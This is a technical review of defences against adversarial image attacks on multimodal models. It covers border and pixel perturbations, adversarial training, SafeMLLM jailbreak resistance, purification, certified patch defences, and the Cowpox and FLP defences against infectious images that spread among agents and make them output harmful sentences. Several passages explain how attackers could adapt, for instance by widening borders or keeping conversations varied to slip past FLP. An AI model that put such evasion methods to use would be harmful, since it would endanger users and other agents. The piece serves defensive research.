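| DALL-E 3 | 95.5% | 95.5% | 45.5% |

Cropping and resizing made little difference. The crop must have left much of the border in place, because pixels that are cut off cannot affect the model, so this did not test removing the whole border. The results after cropping are identical for VQAv2 and SVIT, including the score for normal answers, which may be a copying error.

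Noise did more damage, especially on the DALL-E 3 pictures. On those pictures it also brought normal answers closer to the reference answers, raising their BLEU score from 46.6 to 56.3, as one would expect if it weakened the border's whole effect. The linear toy model does not predict this, because random noise with a standard deviation of 16 levels would shift its score by only about 0.24, compared with the border's 78. The real border evidently depends on fairly exact colours, even though its pixels may take any colour. Lu and colleagues did not repeat the test with a pixel attack.

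Gu and colleagues tested both attacks in their simulation of 256 agents. Each time an agent handled a picture, the software could resize it to between 224 and 448 pixels, mirror it, or compress it as a JPEG at quality 75. They had applied the same random alterations while searching for the adversarial images, using a version of JPEG compression that lets gradients pass through. Both attacks still spread to about 90% of the agents, after which the share producing the harmful sentence in a given round fluctuated.

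For those results, Gu and colleagues used larger budgets than in their main tests, with a border 16 pixels wide and a pixel attack at 32/255. On a 336-pixel image, the wider border covers 18% of the picture instead of 7%. Processing did not stop a prepared attacker here, but it pushed both attacks towards changes that people can see. Routine compression combined with human review is therefore a better defence than one would judge from the infection ratios alone.

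### Cutting off the edge

Cropping the outer 6 pixels from every image before any other processing is guaranteed to stop a 6-pixel border attack. The model never receives the border's colours, so they can't change its answer. Resizing the image before cropping would blend some of the border into the part that remains.

The same cut does little to a pixel attack. In the toy model, removing a 6-pixel strip from a 224-pixel image lowers the shift at ε = 8/255 from 47 to 42. In a real model, the cut also moves the remaining perturbation relative to the encoder's grid of squares, which could break an attack that relies on exact positions. But an attacker can prepare for that by averaging over random crops, as M-Attack-V2 does. This works because part of the pixel perturbation always remains after cropping. It doesn't help a border attack if the cut is as wide as the border, because the cut removes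 the whole perturbation.

The cut removes little that matters from most photographs, but it can remove useful parts of a screenshot. If a picture already has a plain frame, cutting a strip from the frame removes nothing useful, but the software would have to detect the frame first.

An attacker could simply widen the border. Cropping 12 pixels from each side removes 14% of a 336-pixel image, and cropping frames as wide as those of Bissenali and colleagues removes 23%. The attacker could also move the strip inwards, leaving an untouched margin around it, or scatter the same number of pixels over the picture. Neither change needs a new method, since only the mask differs, but a coloured ring through the middle of a photograph is harder to pass off as a decorative frame. Cropping the edge would therefore take away the border attack's main advantage, which is leaving the subject clear.

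A less drastic defence is to ask the model the same question twice, once with the image's border and once without it, and flag the image if the answers conflict. The answer for an unaltered photograph should rarely depend on its outermost pixels. This doubles the computation for each question, and it would miss a trigger-word attack until someone used the trigger.

### Adversarial training

Instead of repairing the image, a developer can train the model on attacks. Redgrave and Czajka describe the standard form of adversarial training, which follows Mądry and colleagues and sets two searches against each other:

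minimise over the model's weights the average of [ the largest loss that any δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε can cause ]

At every training step, the developer uses PGD to search for the perturbation that most increases the current model's error, then adjusts the weights so that the model classifies the perturbed image correctly. Redgrave and Czajka trained their classifiers of small photographs with 10 attack steps of 2/255 per image and their bird classifiers with 32 steps of 1/255, using ε = 8/255 for both. Each attack step requires its own gradient, so training this way takes many times more computation.

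Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on clean images. According to one explanation, which Redgrave and Czajka adopt, ordinary training picks up faint patterns that help predict the label, and adversarial training makes them useless because an attacker can reverse them within ε. Their own method keeps some of these patterns by leaving the important parts of each training image unperturbed. It improved accuracy on clean images while keeping models highly resistant to attacks. An earlier method, PART, instead reduces the perturbation outside the important parts.

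This choice matters for border attacks, which operate at the edge of the image. In a photograph of a bird, PART would train the model least on perturbations at the edge, while Redgrave and Czajka's method would still perturb most of the edge. Neither method would use training perturbations larger than ε.

Suppose training has reduced the toy model's weights until a pixel attack at 8/255 can shift the score by at most 5, and the model gives clean photographs a score of 6, which corresponds to a confidence of 99.8%. No pixel attack within the budget can change its answer. But if the weights are equally large everywhere, a 6-pixel border on a mid-grey image can still shift the score by 5 × 78/47, or about 8.3, which is enough to change the answer.

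The protection would extend to border attacks if training had made the edge of the image less influential. In this example, the model is safe if the outer strip, which contains 10.4% of the pixels, carries less than about 7.5% of the total weight. That could happen without anyone planning it, since the edge of a photograph often contains little information about the subject, but the protection may then vary from model to model.

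A model trained only against 6-pixel borders could learn to ignore the outer strip altogether. It would then be as vulnerable to pixel attacks as a model that receives cropped images, and those attacks would keep about 90% of their strength.

Experiments on classifiers support the point that a defence against one kind of attack may not stop another, though not for borders in particular. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) tested models on several kinds of attack not used in their training, including four new ones. It concluded that training and testing only with an ℓ∞ limit can give "a misleading sense of robustness". *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that defences based on ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks do not generalise to more varied ones. It proposed limiting the training perturbations by perceptual distance, measured with a network as in LPIPS, and reported that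 this defence generalised to unfamiliar attacks. A strip of unrestricted noise could still exceed a perceptual limit, because it looks nothing like the clean edge.

A developer can also train a model directly on attacks confined to part of the image. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020) did this with patches, searching for the most damaging position and colours at each step. A border's position is fixed, so training against a border of known width should be simpler. To cover both attacks, the developer would have to train on borders and pixel attacks together, and *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* warns that the defences of its time did not scale well to several attacks at once.

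### Robust encoders in multimodal models

In a multimodal model, the natural place for adversarial training is the image encoder. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary CLIP with encoders trained to resist perturbations, including two called FARE and Sim-CLIP. FARE starts from CLIP and adjusts it so that a perturbed image gets nearly the same vector as the clean image had before:

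minimise the average of [ the largest value of ‖new encoder(x + δ) − original CLIP(x)‖² for any δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

Since the vectors of clean images hardly change, a developer can replace the encoder in a model such as LLaVA without retraining the language model. This should help against attacks meant to produce either a wrong description or a fixed sentence, because both have to change the image's vectors. But the formula uses ε in the same way as ordinary adversarial training, so the same doubt about border attacks applies.

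### Training the language model to refuse

In *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained all of the model except the image encoder. During training, their method, SafeMLLM, places one set of freely adjustable vectors before a harmful request, where the image tokens would go, and another after it, where an attacker might add text. It does not perturb any images during training.

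Each round of training has two steps. In the attack step, the model's weights stay fixed and the method adjusts the vectors to make the model begin its reply by agreeing instead of refusing. In the defence step, the vectors stay fixed and the method adjusts the adapter and the language model until the model refuses again. The defence step also includes ordinary questions about ordinary pictures, because a model trained only on refusals starts to refuse everything. Without these questions, MiniGPT-4's score for helpful answers fell from 6.81 to 2.10 out of 10.

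Yin and colleagues then attacked the finished models with full access to their weights. Across six open models, one image attack drew harmful answers to 64% of requests on average before SafeMLLM training and 1.5% after it. For another image attack, the rate fell from 35.8% to 0.4%. Instructions written inside an image also stopped working.

Teaching a model to recognise harmful content evidently does not teach it to resist perturbations. VLGuard, an ordinary safety method, trains a model on harmful pictures and questions paired with safe replies. On two LLaVA models, it reduced the success rate of written instructions in images from 43% to 1%, but that of the first perturbation attack only from 67% to 62%.

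SafeMLLM could help against border attacks. Border and pixel attacks both reach the language model as altered image tokens, and the adjustable vectors used in SafeMLLM's training are not tied to ε or to any region of the image. If the training covers the harmful directions in which tokens can move, it should not matter which pixels moved them. None of the six attacks in the test was a border attack, so this is still a prediction.

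SafeMLLM's protection is also narrow because it trains a model to refuse harmful requests. That gives no reason to expect the model to resist an image that makes it describe a panda as a dog. The unchanged encoder would still pass on dog-like features, and there would be no harmful request to refuse.

### Cleaning the image, and guarantees against patches

Purification tries to remove the perturbation before the model receives the image. A common version adds random noise to the image, then uses an image generator to remove the noise and, ideally, the perturbation with it. Gu and colleagues suggest purification and adversarial training for future work, but warn that attackers could adapt to both.

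Noise that hides a pixel attack may be too weak to hide a border attack. Noise of 20 or 30 levels could mask a perturbation of 8 levels, but a border can change colours by 128 levels or more, and enough noise to hide that would also erase much of the photograph. With less noise, a generator might still repaint the border because it looks unnatural, or it might preserve it as a frame. Erasing a suspicious edge and filling it in from the neighbouring pixels would be a more direct defence against a border attack, but it would not stop a pixel attack.

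Certified defences come with a proof that no perturbation of a stated kind can change the answer. One defence against patches makes many copies of the image, each showing only a narrow vertical band, then classifies every copy and takes a vote. If the image is 224 pixels wide and one band starts at each column, wrapping round at the side, there are 224 votes. When the bands are 19 pixels wide, a patch 32 pixels wide can touch 50 of them. If the winning label leads by more than 100 votes, no such patch can overturn the result.

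That guarantee gives no protection against a border, because every vertical band reaches the top and bottom of the image and so includes part of the border. Small square blocks can avoid it. A 224-pixel image has 175 × 175 positions for a block 50 pixels wide, and a 6-pixel border touches only 13% of them. The vote would then be safe whenever the winning label leads by more than 27 percentage points. A certificate therefore holds for the attack shape used in its proof and has to be recalculated for a border.

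Neither version protects against a pixel attack, which can alter every block. Voting is also harder for a multimodal model than for a classifier, because two correct descriptions of a picture rarely use the same words.

### Attacks adapted to a defence

A defence can look strong just because the attacker in the test did not know about it. Redgrave and Czajka note that many promising defences later failed against more determined attackers. They test their own classifiers with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes one that needs no gradients. This guards against overrating a defence that makes the gradient useless to the attacker but leaves the weakness in place.

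Jiang and colleagues describe a case in which asking a multimodal model to reason step by step before answering made it slightly harder to fool with existing attacks. Researchers then built the Stop-Reasoning Attack, which makes the model skip its reasoning. Jiang and colleagues conclude that defences for multimodal models often lag behind attacks, partly because most address only one type of input.

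The studies above meet this standard to different degrees. Gu and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the resizing and compression, and the attacks still worked. Żołna and colleagues tested rescaling on frames that weren't designed to withstand it, so their result probably overstates the protection. Yin and colleagues let the attacker use the defended model's weights but tested only standard attacks.

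### When an infection among agents dies out

In a group of agents, a defence does not have to stop every attack. It only has to make the adversarial image disappear faster than it spreads. Gu and colleagues worked out the condition by adding recovery to the earlier formula for the spread of the image. As before, c is the share of carriers and β the chance that a carrier who asks the questions passes the image on. The new quantity, γ, is the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round:

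cₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ) × cₜ + ½ × β × cₜ × (1 − cₜ)

While the image is rare, almost every partner is uninfected. Each carrier asks the questions in half of the rounds, so it produces β/2 new carriers per round on average, and it disappears as a carrier with probability γ. The infection dies out if the losses are at least as large as the gains:

β ≤ 2γ

If β is larger than 2γ, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β instead. For example, let β be 0.8:

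| Chance of losing the image per round (γ) | 2γ | Long-run share of carriers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 87.5% |
| 0.30 | 0.6 | 25% |
| 0.40 | 0.8 | 0% |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | 0% |

In the last row, a small infection shrinks to 0.95 of its size each round, so it halves about every 13 or 14 rounds. Since β cannot exceed 1, any defence that removes the image from at least half of its carriers in every round satisfies the condition, however effective the image is. The formula contains neither ε nor h, so the condition is the same for both attacks.

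Gu and colleagues use a separate quantity, α, for the chance that a carrier produces the harmful sentence in a given round. A filter that deletes harmful text lowers α but does not change β or γ, so the image would keep spreading silently and could trigger the harmful sentence again wherever the filter is missing.

The image leaves a smaller album sooner. An agent receives a new picture in about half of the rounds, so a picture stays for about 20 rounds in an album of ten and 4 rounds in an album of two. Reducing the albums from ten pictures to two lowered the share of agents producing the harmful sentence at round 16 from 78% to 54% for the 6-pixel border, and from 85% to 44% for the pixel attack at 8/255.

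But this only delayed the infection. With γ = 1/4 and a perfect image, the formula predicts that half of the agents would carry it in the long run, yet over 90% were producing the sentence by about round 24 with every budget tested. The formula assumes that a carrier's chance of recovery is fixed, but in the simulation a carrier can receive a fresh copy before the old one drops out, so recovery becomes rarer as the infection grows. A real defence therefore needs some margin beyond β = 2γ.

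### Cowpox: spreading a cure

*Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) spreads a harmless picture by the same route as the attack. The defender controls only a few agents, because a large system may run on devices owned by many people.

When a defended agent talks to others, a language model checks its answers for harmful content. If an answer looks suspicious, the agent uses the picture that caused it to compute a cure, then replaces that picture in its album with the cure. The cure is a picture changed so that the search program ranks it above the adversarial image whenever the conversation resembles the harmful one. Other agents then select the cure, pass it on and stop selecting the adversarial image.

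The defender can make the cure from the adversarial image itself or from an unrelated harmless picture. Using the adversarial image takes fewer steps because the search program already ranks it highly. Wu and colleagues found that optimising the ranking alone usually removed the harmful effect, although they had expected to need a second term in the loss. Agents' answers about the cured picture closely resembled their answers about the clean one, with BLEU scores between 0.82 and 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers about the adversarial image scored about 0.01.

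The main test had 128 agents, four of them defended. The table gives results for cures made from the adversarial image.

| Attack | Highest share infected at once, undefended | Highest share with Cowpox | Infected in round 50 with Cowpox | Infected at least once by round 32 with Cowpox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border, h = 6 | 99.21% | 74.22% | 3.13% | 90.63% |
| Border, h = 8 | 99.21% | 75.78% | 1.56% | 91.41% |
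| Pixel, ε = 8/255 | 99.21% | 55.47% | 3.13% | 83.59% |
| Pixel, ε = 16/255 | 100.00% | 68.75% | 2.34% | 89.84% |

Cowpox works on both attacks, but slowly. Most agents produce the harmful sentence at least once before the cure reaches them, which would be too late if the sentence were a command to delete an account. The figures are lower for the pixel attack at 8/255, but that image also spread more slowly without a defence, so they do not prove that Cowpox works better against pixel attacks.

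The undefended results contain an error. For the 6-pixel border, the paper reports that 43.75% of agents had been infected at least once by round 16 but that 60.94% were infected in that round, which is impossible because the first figure should include everyone in the second. The overall pattern is more trustworthy than the individual figures, since the share of agents infected in round 50 is at least 93% without Cowpox and about 3% or less with it.

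Increasing the number of defended agents from one to sixteen lowered the highest share of agents infected at once from 100% to about 40%. The language model that checks answers does not have to be very accurate, because a defended agent usually encounters the adversarial image several times. In the test, the model missed 12.5% of cases with a single check per answer.

Wu and colleagues tried an adapted attack, in which the attacker obtained the cure and kept optimising it until the image was harmful again and ranked above the original cure. Released at round 65, the new image caused a second outbreak with a lower peak than the first. They argue that the defender has a lasting advantage because the attacker needs an image that is both highly ranked and harmful, while the defender needs only a high rank. But a cure must also be harmless, so their argument does not prove that a suitable one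 always exists, though it does give a plausible reason why cures are easier to find.

Cowpox has other drawbacks. The agents tend to choose the same one or two cures repeatedly, which makes their conversations monotonous, and the cure cannot restore everything lost from the original picture. The defence also depends on somebody recognising the output as harmful, so an image that spread a believable falsehood might go undetected.

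### Foresight-Guided Local Purification: searching each album

Ma and colleagues designed Foresight-Guided Local Purification (FLP) to remove the adversarial image without replacing it. Before each conversation, every agent tests itself by simulating conversations between different characters, using pictures from its own album, and checking how varied the results are.

The test relies on a weakness that an infectious image can hardly avoid. To spread, it has to win the search for many different conversations. An agent with a clean album will choose different pictures for a cheerful teacher and a gloomy sailor, but an infected agent will choose the adversarial image for both and say the same thing about it. FLP measures the variety of the chosen pictures by their entropy:

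entropy = −[ p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … ]

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the imaginary conversations that used each picture. The default of four characters makes two pairs. The entropy is 0 if both pairs choose the same picture and log 2, or about 0.69, if they choose different ones. Two random choices from an album of ten would match one time in ten, so this measure alone would often raise a false alarm. To reduce these, FLP also compares the meaning of the conversations and treats an agent as infected only if both measures are low. Ma and colleagues found false alarms in 12.3% of clean agents with entropy alone and 6.8% with both measures.

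If the agent's conversations changed suddenly, the adversarial image has probably just arrived, so the agent deletes its newest picture. Otherwise, FLP splits the album in half, tests each half and keeps splitting any half that fails. It deletes a failing group once the group has three pictures or fewer. An album of ten splits into two groups of five, and a group of five that fails splits into groups of two and three, so FLP usually deletes one or two harmless pictures along with the adversarial one.

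Ma and colleagues tested FLP in the simulation described earlier, where every agent became infected without a defence. With FLP, the share of agents that ever became infected over 64 rounds was 5.47% for the 6-pixel border, 3.12% for the 8-pixel border and 1.56% for the pixel attack at 8/255. It was zero for the 10- and 12-pixel borders and for the pixel attacks at 4/255, 16/255 and 32/255. The highest share was only seven of the 128 agents, so there is no sign that either attack gets past FLP more easily. In their tests, Cowpox again let almost all the agents become infected at least once.

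The condition β ≤ 2γ explains why FLP can work so well with an imperfect test. In a separate experiment, FLP detected between 88% and 100% of infected agents, depending on the attack, and in another it removed 97.7% of the adversarial images. Even at the lowest of these rates, FLP would remove the image from well over half of its carriers in each round.

False alarms are a larger problem than the paper suggests. Ma and colleagues report that 85% to 88% of flagged agents were infected, in a test where they say 70% of agents carried the image. The reported rates fit a test in which 30% carried it, so the paper probably swapped the infected and clean shares. Infections are normally much rarer than either figure. With four carriers among 128 agents and a false-alarm rate of 6.5%, FLP would flag about four infected agents and eight clean ones. In a group with no infections, about eight agents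 would search or trim their albums unnecessarily in every round.

Over many rounds, such deletions could remove useful pictures. In the removal experiment, agents kept 80.6% of their harmless pictures. With FLP on LLaVA-1.5, agents chose as wide a variety of pictures over 64 rounds as a group that wasn't attacked, while under Cowpox the variety was 41% to 60% of that level. On InternVL2, FLP preserved only 54% of the variety.

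FLP also takes a lot of computation. Before each real conversation, each of the two agents plays through at least two imaginary ones, making at least four simulated conversations in total. Ma and colleagues suggest running these while devices are idle. They report that four characters take twice as long as one, but this compares two versions of FLP rather than comparing FLP with using no defence.

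They did not test an attack adapted to FLP. They argue that one would be hard to build, because an image cannot both dominate the agents' choices and leave their behaviour varied. The argument works for an image that always produces the same sentence. But FLP raises an alarm only when both measures are low, so an attacker needs to keep only one of them high. Bailey and colleagues made images that caused LLaVA to copy the user's message into a command, so the output changed with each message. An infectious image with a similar effect might be chosen every time and still produce conversations varied enough to avoid an alarm.
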